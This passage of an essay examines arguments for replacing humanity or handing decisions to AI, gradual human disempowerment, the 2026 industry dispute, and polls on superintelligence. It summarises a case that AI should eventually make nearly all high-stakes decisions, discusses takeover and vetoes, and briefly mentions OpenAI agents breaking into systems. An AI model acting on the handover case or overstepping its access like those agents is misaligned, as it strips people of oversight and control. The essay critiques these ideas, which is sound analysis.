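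The example's assumptions favor the successor. If people think there is only a one in four chance that it is good, replacing humanity now is worth 0.75, so they should keep the human future, which is worth 1, unless they learn more. A test that is right 80% of the time raises the expected value from 1 to 1.25. Here it is the successionists who need the test, since without it there is no case for replacement. The same is true at even odds if a bad successor would be worth −3 rather than 0 because its machines would suffer. Replacing humanity now would then be worth 0 on average.

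If no useful test will ever exist, the original example favours replacing humanity immediately, because replacement has an expected value of 1.5 and keeping humanity has a value of 1. Many people will find that absurd, and they can reject it without disputing the odds. Someone who regards a future three times as good as only 1.7 times as desirable would value immediate replacement at 0.85 and keep humanity. Their reason would be that they dislike the gamble, not that they are waiting for evidence.

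Even a perfect test is useless if humanity is doomed anyway. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans have absolute intrinsic value and that people should preserve them from extinction. They consider a successor that could preserve and hand down what was valuable about humanity if a threat such as climate change or an incurable virus had pushed it to the brink. If the human future is worth 0 in any case, a successor worth 3 or 0 cannot make things worse, so people lose nothing by building it untested, though they would first need to be sure that they were doomed.

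### Whether the same ignorance favours the machines

A successionist can reply that if nobody can show the machines would be better, nobody can show they would be worse either. Doubts about whether a machine is conscious, for example, do not automatically make its expected value lower than a human's. An AI that is only 70% likely to be conscious might, if it is, have richer experiences than any human.

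This is a fair reply to anyone who is confident that a successor would be worse, but the argument for waiting doesn't depend on that confidence. In the original example, people expect the successor to be 50% better than humanity, and waiting for a good test is still the better choice because replacement can't be undone.

But waiting can be irreversible too, because humanity might die out before the results arrive. The test has to be accurate enough to justify that risk. If it is right 80% of the time, waiting stops being worthwhile once the total risk of extinction during the wait exceeds about 12%. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, people could wait up to 125 years for such a test. At 1% a year, they could wait only 12.5 years, or 29 years if the test were perfect.

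Waiting to learn more also helps only if people can and will act on what they learn. Suppose they wait for a perfect test, but there is only a 50% chance that they would act on a result favouring the machines, because a government had permanently banned successors or nobody in power wanted to step aside. Waiting is then worth 1.5, no more than replacing humanity at once. Successionists who fear that delay would entrench human rule are right to count this risk against waiting.

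Research also has to be under way. If nobody studies consciousness or the values of AI for ten years, people will know no more about them than they did at the start.

### Whether "better" has a neutral meaning

Some critics think looking for a test is misguided, because no neutral standard of "better" exists. Vox's article on the successionists sides with Bernard Williams on this point. If the critics are right, their argument weakens the case for replacement more than the case for delay, because a successionist who tells people they ought to give way needs a standard that applies even to those who reject it.

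The calculation above needs no such thing. Anyone can put in their own values and check whether more information would change their choice. Whether a machine feels pain is also a question of fact, though people disagree about how much its pain should count.

Pearce does not accept that value depends on a point of view. He believes that pleasure and pain reveal an objective measure of what is bad, which would give people and machines a common standard. If he is right, people need a test for suffering. But he doubts that digital minds are possible, so the machines would probably fail by his standard.

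At the other extreme, Hoel, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, takes it as an axiom that people should give moral weight to the future only if they find it recognisably human. He argues this partly because people are less able to judge a civilisation the more it differs from them. This standard is at least easy to apply, but a recognisably human future could be cruel, and people have often failed to see the good in unfamiliar ways of life. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, because some humans are sociopaths and sadists.

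In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel suggests that future minds might have capacities people cannot conceive of, and that these might earn them a higher kind of moral consideration. People may be as unable to understand what made such minds matter as a sea turtle is to understand cryptocurrency. If so, a test that people designed now would miss it. But nobody wrongs beings who don't exist by declining to create them, so the mere possibility of such minds is a poor reason to hurry.

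People who had enhanced their minds gradually might be able to report on such capacities, but Alexander doubts there will be many of them. He observes that humans have never merged with their tools, and that merging with AI would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it might no longer be the same brain. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess engine could beat an engine alone, but now the human adds nothing. If enhanced people keep up with AI for only a similar period, that may be the best time to ask them what they have found.

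Joe Carlsmith, who writes about the philosophy of AI risk, instead describes the successor as a wiser civilisation in which people use AI tools to think more clearly and find out what is actually good (The Trajectory, *Joe Carlsmith*). People would not have to settle the standard for what is better beforehand, because they would improve it as they went. But they would have to notice if the AI helping them refine their values had started to replace those values with its own.

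## Should living people hand decisions over to AI?

People could survive a singularity and live comfortably while AI makes the important decisions. Transferring those decisions from people to AI is called a handover, or handoff. It goes further than asking AI for advice, because the AI's decision stands even when people disagree with it. People might choose a handover because they think AI would decide better, or they might drift into one as companies and governments find they can manage without people.

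### The case that AI would decide better

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI should eventually make nearly all high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. Like Shiller, the blogger expects designers to give AI a better character than evolution gave humans, because they can deliberately train it to be honest and compassionate. The blogger also argues that a superintelligence would be better at hard practical questions, such as how to divide the resources of space without wasting them in competition, and that an intelligence explosion might require decisions faster than any human could make them.

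The blogger thinks AI models are already kinder and more reflective than people, and says he or she would prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. The evidence for the models' kindness and reflectiveness comes mostly from their answers to questions, and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents show that good answers do not guarantee good behaviour.

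Bentham's Bulldog is very worried that putting an AI in charge and giving it the values people hold now could lock in moral mistakes. Almost every past society did things that people now find appalling, such as torturing prisoners, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. The essay suggests that people today may be making a serious mistake by ignoring the suffering of wild animals. They could make a worse one by neglecting digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers), which might one day vastly outnumber humans.

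The essay therefore favours AIs that study moral philosophy and change their aims when they find good arguments. The AIs should follow objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise find a compromise among the views people would reach after careful reflection. Suppose half of humanity would end up wanting the greatest total welfare, 30% would take a person-affecting view, and 20% would think an extra life good only above a certain level of welfare. The AIs would then make the decisions that a parliament with seats in those proportions would make.

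Bentham's Bulldog guesses that this compromise would achieve less than a tenth of the value of a world run on the true morality, and that continued human control would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If those guesses are right, refusing a handover loses more than 99% of the future's potential value, or more than 90% if there is no true morality. The argument depends heavily on these guesses, because a small advantage would hardly justify giving up control.

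Bentham's Bulldog doesn't want a handover now. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other aims, are far more intelligent than humans, and are excellent at philosophy. The AIs should also have stable preferences, which current models lack, but be willing to revise their values for good reasons. They should first have proved themselves at less important work, such as running a company.

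### How people could lose control without a takeover

People might lose control long before AI met those conditions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen even if no AI ever tried to seize power. They observe that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. But these systems also need people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need protects human interests more than voting does, though it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

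**The economy.** Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output has gone to workers' pay for over a century. People can buy what they want mainly because somebody needs their work, and AI could end that need. A company that lets AI make fast decisions about investment and suppliers will tend to beat one that waits for a human to approve them. AI workers are also easy to copy, and employers do not owe them a minimum wage. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, which speeds up the change. People may not see the change coming from wages, which in one simplified model rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

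People might even get richer during this process. Suppose they direct 70% of all spending today, and their spending grows by 5% a year while spending directed by AI grows by 30%. After twenty years people could buy about 2.7 times as much, but they would direct only about 3% of all spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for land and energy, so that people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

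**Culture.** Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, spread and consume most of culture, a harmful ideology could survive without healthy human followers. In an early example that did little damage, a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

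Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. If its police and soldiers were also automated, it would no longer need people who could refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

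A healthy state could respond to a failing economy by, for instance, taxing AI and paying everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them. Companies that profit from AI would also have more money to spend on lobbying. Aligning individual AI systems would not prevent this, because it could happen even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

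Some countries have escaped the tendency described in the comparison with oil states. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners also keep their votes after they stop working. Yet Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, so its example can't show how a state would treat citizens it did not need. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might provoke voters into stopping that progress while they still could.

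Kulveit and colleagues recommend taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI may own, and rules that require humans to oversee critical decisions. They expect most of these limits to be stopgaps, because the more valuable the forbidden uses of AI become, the harder companies and countries will try to get around the rules. They also suggest giving people AI delegates to represent their interests in systems that have become too fast for humans. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

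### The dispute of late 2026

AI executives began to argue about this in public in the autumn of 2026. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people hold this belief because the outcome seems inevitable, not because they think it is good. His written version, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, describes a hypothetical company whose AI can do almost everything, including research, negotiation and manufacturing. If human managers only slow it down, they have a powerful incentive to let the AI run the company. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes much the same process.

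On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He found it hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. He wanted the industry to leave its default path but did not say whether Meta was on it. Common Dreams quotes the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who complained that Wang had not promised that Meta would slow down or asked the government to require it. Fithian proposed immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating an international halt with China.

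Three days later Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic. Mills reported for Axios a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills linked this view to Amodei, who said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei also described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. But Mills noted that Amodei wants people to stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse, and quoted a spokesperson who said Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

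Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) explains that he distinguished between governing and completing tasks. He opposes letting AI govern. He has mixed views about letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish, since these uses could save many lives but might also eliminate jobs or speed up AI development too much. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism.

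Most of Amodei's earlier remarks fit his distinction, because an AI that drives a car does not govern anyone. His remark about distributing resources fits less well, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he presented it as one possibility and suggested that the AI's judgements could derive from human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out that his reply did not address these remarks. In December, Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that other leaders at Anthropic had supported a handover much more explicitly. Their views are a reason to watch what the company does, but weak evidence that Amodei was lying about his own.

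The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that Amodei's denial matched his previous public statements, but he thinks the problem is larger than one executive's beliefs. He claims that no AI company has a workable plan for building superintelligence and keeping people in charge of it. Every alternative to a handover he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last, and the only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. Nothing Wang or Amodei said in November refutes him, because both described what they wanted to avoid without explaining how people would stay in control of something far more capable than themselves. But Mowshowitz's claim is about the plans that exist in 2026, so it leaves open whether someone could devise a better one with more time.

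### Better decisions or self-government?

Amodei's main argument against rule by AI would hold even if AI made better decisions. For thousands of years, he wrote, supporters of autocracy have claimed that it is faster and more decisive than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks people should not give up self-determination even if it is true. He wrote that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI" in a statement that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints at length.

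Bentham's Bulldog replies that democracies already leave many decisions to others. Voters elect representatives, children cannot vote, and nobody thinks the public must approve each new line of cancer research. On many views, voting is valuable only because it tends to lead to better decisions.

These comparisons leave out what makes the arrangements acceptable. Voters can dismiss their representatives, and children get the vote when they grow up. Cancer researchers choose the means to an end that nearly everyone shares, whereas a governing superintelligence would choose the ends too. It is also much easier to show that an AI does better than people in some jobs than in others. Accident statistics can show that a self-driving car is better than a human driver because everyone agrees that accidents are bad, but statistics can't settle how much comfort people should give up for the sake of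 wild animals.

Bentham's Bulldog would answer that a superintelligent philosopher could work this out, and that people could first test its ability, for example by having professional philosophers assess it. But the essay also argues that humans are bad at moral questions and would probably ignore the right answers if an AI told them. People with such poor moral judgement would struggle to certify that an AI's was excellent. They could check whether its arguments were consistent and well informed, but a clever defence of a false morality might also pass that test.

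Consent raises a similar difficulty. Suppose people would refuse to make large sacrifices for wild animals if an AI advised them to. They would have good reason not to put that AI in charge if they knew it would then impose those sacrifices, and if they didn't know, they would not really have agreed. Bentham's Bulldog compares a handover to leaving the world to future generations, whose values people also can't control. Most people find the latter easier to accept because they raise those generations themselves and will not have to live under most of their decisions.

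In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) finds it hard to see where most of humanity would consent to a handover, or what democracy would mean afterwards. A worldwide vote would answer part of this objection, but the voters could not consent on behalf of people born later. John Stuart Mill argued that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that justified it. Similarly, a democratic vote is a much better justification for a handover that later voters can end than for a permanent one.

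The argument from self-government is harder to apply if AIs are conscious. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that a handover could happen just by giving digital minds political rights. They might be so numerous that they would soon make nearly all the decisions, and humans could stop this only by denying them the vote. Anyone who believes people should have a say in the laws they live under has to take this seriously. But democracy depends on nobody being able to manufacture voters. A digital mind that copied itself enough times before an election would win it, whatever the merits of its views. People could avoid the worst of this conflict by limiting how many such minds anyone may create and by agreeing, before any exist, on how to represent them.

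Ball instead defends human control on the grounds that people built civilisation and are therefore entitled to go on running it, even if AIs join the conversation, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. The Salient's critic agrees with the conclusion but thinks Ball says too little about what makes human life worth defending. Ball's argument would also weaken as AI did more of the building. Self-government is a firmer basis for human control because it depends on who has to live with a decision, not on who contributed most to civilisation.

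### Handing over some decisions and keeping others

People can value self-government and still let AI decide many things. Many democracies let an independent central bank set interest rates, but the legislature defines the bank's task and can change the law. An AI could run a power grid or allocate hospital beds on similar terms. The AI 2040 plan is riskier because it would give aligned AIs the final say over a few matters, such as nuclear weapons, and people might have no chance to correct a mistake.

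Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, is at the other extreme. He writes that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and humanity. Teslo asks how anyone could ever be sure that it was benevolent.

Amodei's distinction between performing tasks and governing is a sensible place to start, but it may not be enough by itself. Drafting a bill is a task, and so are forecasting its effects, summarising public comments on it and auditing the department that carries it out. If AI does all of these, a minister who signs the bill may be choosing only in name. To make a real choice, the minister would need rival proposals from independent sources and enough time to compare them.

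A human veto is another way to keep some control. Bentham's Bulldog objects that giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would only make Carlsen play worse. Whether this applies to an AI depends on how much harm its rare mistakes would do. Suppose one in a hundred of its decisions is bad, and human reviewers block half of the bad ones but also a tenth of the good ones. In a thousand decisions they would block 5 bad ones and 99 good ones, so the veto would be worthwhile only if a bad decision did at least about 20 times as much harm as blocking a good one. If only one decision in ten thousand were bad, the harm would have to be about 2,000 times as great. As AI improves, people should therefore give up their veto over routine matters and keep it for decisions such as starting a war or changing the constitution, where a single mistake could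 be ruinous.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests handing over power only if AIs from several companies agree on the plan. If three AIs each had an independent 10% chance of supporting a disastrous plan, the chance that all three would support it would be 0.1%. But companies train their models on much the same human writing, using similar methods. If the models shared a flaw, that chance could be close to 10%.

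A handover could also be limited to certain regions of space. One of Panickssery's readers suggested dividing the universe, with humans keeping the solar system and AIs deciding what to do with the distant stars. This would work only if the AIs kept to the bargain after they had become far more powerful than humans.

### What people would need to take decisions back

Bentham's Bulldog thinks an early handover should be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. The essay also argues that human control can be irreversible, since people have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods, and that starting with AI in charge is not obviously riskier. But as Greenblatt told Barnett, people who keep control can still give it up later, while people who have given it up can get it back only if the superintelligence lets them.

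People may also fail to use a legal right to end a handover. Two-thirds of US states can require Congress to call a convention to amend the Constitution, but they have never done so. To use their right, people would first have to notice that something was wrong. They could do this without following the AI's reasoning, just as a patient can change doctors without knowing medicine. But the patient must be able to tell that the treatment is failing and must have another doctor to go to. People would likewise need information about their health, income and freedom that did not come from the AI in charge, and advice from humans or other AIs independent of it.

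Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that could give an earlier warning, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation, which may show whether people can still understand the law. These measures would be most useful if governments agreed beforehand on the levels at which they would act, because growing prosperity could otherwise lead people to ignore the trend.

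People would also need to know which services would fail if they switched the AI off, and how to run them without it, even if less well. A government could find out by running a ministry or a hospital without AI for a week each year. If the ministry or hospital could not function for that week, that part of the handover would already be irreversible in practice. A handover could become irreversible within a generation. Suppose doctors work for forty years and their ages are evenly spread. If medical schools stopped training people, half the doctors would have retired after twenty years, and after forty none would be left to take over from the machines.

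## What do the public and AI researchers want?

Häggström thinks most of the world's people should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Nobody has held a global vote on this. The nearest evidence comes from opinion polls, most of them in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population.

### The call for a ban and the 64% poll

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. So did five Nobel laureates, the Duchess of Sussex and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle,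 Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. More than 70,000 people have signed it. The list shows how varied the opposition is, but it can't be used to estimate how common that opposition is, because the signatories are self-selected.

The institute released a poll at the same time, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The firm described "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. It told respondents that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks, then asked how such AI should be developed. The headline result, 64%, combines the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with the 34% who would allow it only after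 confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Only the second group clearly agrees with the Statement, which would lift the ban once its conditions were met. Another 16% favoured development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, summed up the findings differently in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His number appears to count everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible", a figure in the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). If so, it includes people who were unsure and people who would let companies carry on as normal.

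Majorities of respondents also accepted reasons both for and against building superhuman AI. Two-thirds thought solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it, and two-thirds thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to. While 83% called curing diseases a good reason to build "expert-level AI", which would match skilled humans, only 58% called "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 22% called it a bad reason. Some people may have been reacting to the more powerful AI, but others may not want aging and death to end, although Bostrom's case for an early launch assumes they do.

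Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. The poll found 64% support for an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, and at least as much support for regulating AI like software. At least 28% of respondents must therefore have supported both, although software companies can usually release a product without proving anything to a regulator. People often agree with any sensible-sounding policy a pollster suggests, so support for one policy is weaker evidence of what they want than a choice between several.

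Bryson Gillette also found more caution among people who knew more about AI. Of those who scored high on a test about what AI can already do, 72% thought superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or never be built, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the test included questions on whether AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and people already worried about AI are more likely to answer yes. People who described themselves as experts, by contrast, were unusually open to unrestricted development.

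### Too fast, but not to be stopped

Most Americans think AI in general is moving too quickly. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in October by the Los Angeles Times (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

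Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same result for February, with 63% saying AI is advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly. Pew also recorded 16% as "not sure", and the two sets of answers are not directly comparable, so the similar results don't show that the break-ins by AI agents over the summer changed nobody's mind.

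Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart. In a poll at the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. Trump attacked efforts to slow AI between the two polls, but the polls also came from different firms. Their results by age differ too. In May, adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to think the pace was about right, while in October people under 30 were more worried than people over 60.

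What people want done about AI depends heavily on the choices pollsters give them. Pollsters asked several versions of the question in September 2026, after Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill everyone. The table uses The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) for Politico's survey, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* for the Reuters/Ipsos survey, and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for Quinnipiac's. The last two Quinnipiac percentages come from the Egyptian news site El Balad.

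| Poll | Sample and date | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults, four days to 20 September | Whether slowing development would be good or bad | Good 55%, bad 13%, others unsure or silent |
| Quinnipiac | US adults, released 30 September | What companies should do about powerful AI | Stop until its safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47%, keep the current pace 14%, speed up 5% |

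Nearly half of Politico's respondents chose a pause, but only 30% of Quinnipiac's chose to stop when they could also choose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of 2,051 adults, interviewed on 16–18 September, wanted to stop AI completely. Yet more than two-thirds of the more than 1,300 likely voters polled by Data for Progress supported the Sanders and Casar proposal, according to Common Dreams. That proposal would ban superintelligence completely but halt other advanced development only until a regulator had set rules. Together, these polls suggest that Americans want slower development with safety checks, that a large minority would accept a temporary stop, and that few want to give up AI altogether.

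Most Americans prefer careful AI development even when pollsters mention competition with China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten of the 1,001 registered voters polled in December 2025 chose careful development over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Reuters and Ipsos found that 73% preferred safe and responsible development and 23% preferred staying ahead. But most people in the CBS poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and 69% in Quinnipiac's thought it important to keep competing. These people want to slow down and keep the lead, which is possible only if China slows down too or if the American lead is large enough to survive a slowdown.

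Adding detail to a question can also change the answers. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites two versions of a question from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in 2023. In both, 72% favoured slowing AI down, but support for speeding it up was 8% in the short version and 15% in the more detailed one. A question would be more useful still if it included a trade-off, such as whether people would wait ten years longer for a cancer cure in order to cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. None of these questions did, though Binder's and Bostrom's models are about that kind of choice.

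### What Anthropic's staff expect

People who think AI is moving too fast may expect much less change than its developers do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the American public with the staff of Anthropic, where the study was done. The samples were 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, both surveyed in August, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. In a September survey of 7,613 adults, 44% expected this.

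The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now but differed over how fast it would improve. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Anthropic's staff know more about what is in development, but they also work for a company whose value depends on expectations of AI progress.

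The published findings cover what people expect, not how fast they want AI to develop, so they can't show that Anthropic's staff want to go faster than the public does. It is also unclear how the public's wishes would change if people came to share the staff's forecasts, since some would be more frightened and others would see more to gain.

The forecasts also show how unsettled people's opinions about unfamiliar technology are. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 49% expected superhuman AI within five years, by late 2030. The description they had read included scientific discoveries far beyond what human researchers could achieve. Ten months later, when AI was much more capable, only 39% in Anthropic's survey expected AI to make even one Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Many people seem to form a view while answering, partly from what the pollster has just told them.

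### What AI researchers think

Surveys of AI researchers have asked more often about danger than about pace. In the largest, in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned more than 2,700 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Roussel and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster such as human extinction. According to Scher and colleagues, the 38% were judging what would happen if people built AI that could outperform humans at every task.

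Grace and colleagues also asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make the researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Many of them therefore saw a serious chance of disaster but didn't want to slow down, perhaps because they expected large benefits or thought slowing down would not help. But they answered three years ago, before AI agents broke into real companies and before AI did much of the work of improving AI, so it would be a mistake to quote their preferences as the profession's view in late 2026.

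Survey results depend as much on which experts answer as on when they answer. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found that 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

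The same problem affected what was once the most cited survey. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to suppose that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then asked, "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" Of 549 people, 170 replied. On average, they gave an 18% chance of an existential catastrophe. The average was 24% among people from conferences on artificial general intelligence, who were the most likely to reply, and 8% among the most cited AI researchers. Weighting the four groups equally would have lowered the overall average to 14%.

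Müller and Bostrom also describe a much older poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. About half of those who answered a question about an eventual machine takeover called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

### How people judge extinction

Polls on AI mix what people think will happen with how bad they think it would be. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber separated the two in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a study of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody ranks these in the same order, so they asked which step down is worse, from no catastrophe to 80% dead or from 80% dead to extinction.

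Someone who counts only the deaths will choose the first step, which kills four times as many people, while someone who cares about all the generations that would never exist will choose the second. Fewer than a quarter of the people who read the plain version chose the second step, but about three-quarters of those told that humanity would otherwise have a very long future, far better than the present, did. Nearly half chose it when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them.

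Both sides of the argument over Bostrom's person-affecting model can find support here. Answers to the plain version fit his remark that people give little weight to distant generations. Answers to the other versions suggest that many people care about the future when reminded of it, and that they had been thinking mainly of those who would die. It is unclear which answer reflects people's real opinion, because a reminder about the future might correct an oversight or push people towards the answer the researchers had in mind.

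Humans lived in the good future in that experiment, so the results don't show whether people would value it equally if machines lived in it instead. The closest evidence on replacement is the 2025 poll, in which 66% called potential human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, and 65% said the same about AI replacing human decision-making. Another 23% called extinction a bad reason. Most of them are much more likely to have thought extinction too improbable to matter than to be successionists, but their answers don't show which.

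A survey on succession would have to use Schubert and colleagues' method, changing one detail at a time: whether the machines are conscious, whether they live better lives than people, and whether humanity is wiped out by force, dwindles through falling birth rates or simply loses its dominance. If most people objected to a violent takeover but not to a voluntary decline, they would be defending rights. If they objected to both equally, their view would be closer to Panickssery's loyalty to her own kind.

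### Whether a majority could consent

Even a perfect survey would not settle whether 51% of people may accept a risk of death on behalf of the other 49%. Democracies do this with small risks, such as those from roads and power stations, but the size of the risk matters. Scher and colleagues point out that governments demand strict safeguards in the nuclear industry against dangers hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction. Few people would say that a majority may expose everyone else to a 10% chance of death in the hope of living longer.

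People who want an early launch can answer that waiting also needs consent. A patient who will die in two years never agreed to a ban on the technology that might save them. The patient has a serious claim, because a ban actively stops other people from trying to help. If every risk needed everyone's consent, neither launching nor banning would be permissible.

Majority votes may be unavoidable, then, but a launch could have a higher threshold than a delay, because a launch is irreversible and people can vote again on a delay. Suppose people vote every year, and each time there is a 10% chance that a majority approves a launch, perhaps after a run of good news. If the votes are independent, the chance of at least one approval in ten years is 65%. Supporters of a launch have an advantage because they need to win only once. Requiring two-thirds of the vote, or two approvals several years apart,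 would reduce that advantage, though the patient with two years left might not live to see a launch.

A vote cannot settle how large the risk is, so it is sensible that under the Statement on Superintelligence, scientists would judge safety and the public would decide whether to go ahead. The Statement does not specify how much public agreement would count as "strong", or whether people outside the United States would have a say.

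The polls are also better evidence of refusal than of consent, because refusing something takes less understanding than consenting to it. Even if 90% of respondents favoured superintelligence, their answers to a few poll questions could not amount to consent. But the polls are reasonable evidence that consent is missing, and at present most Americans have not given it.
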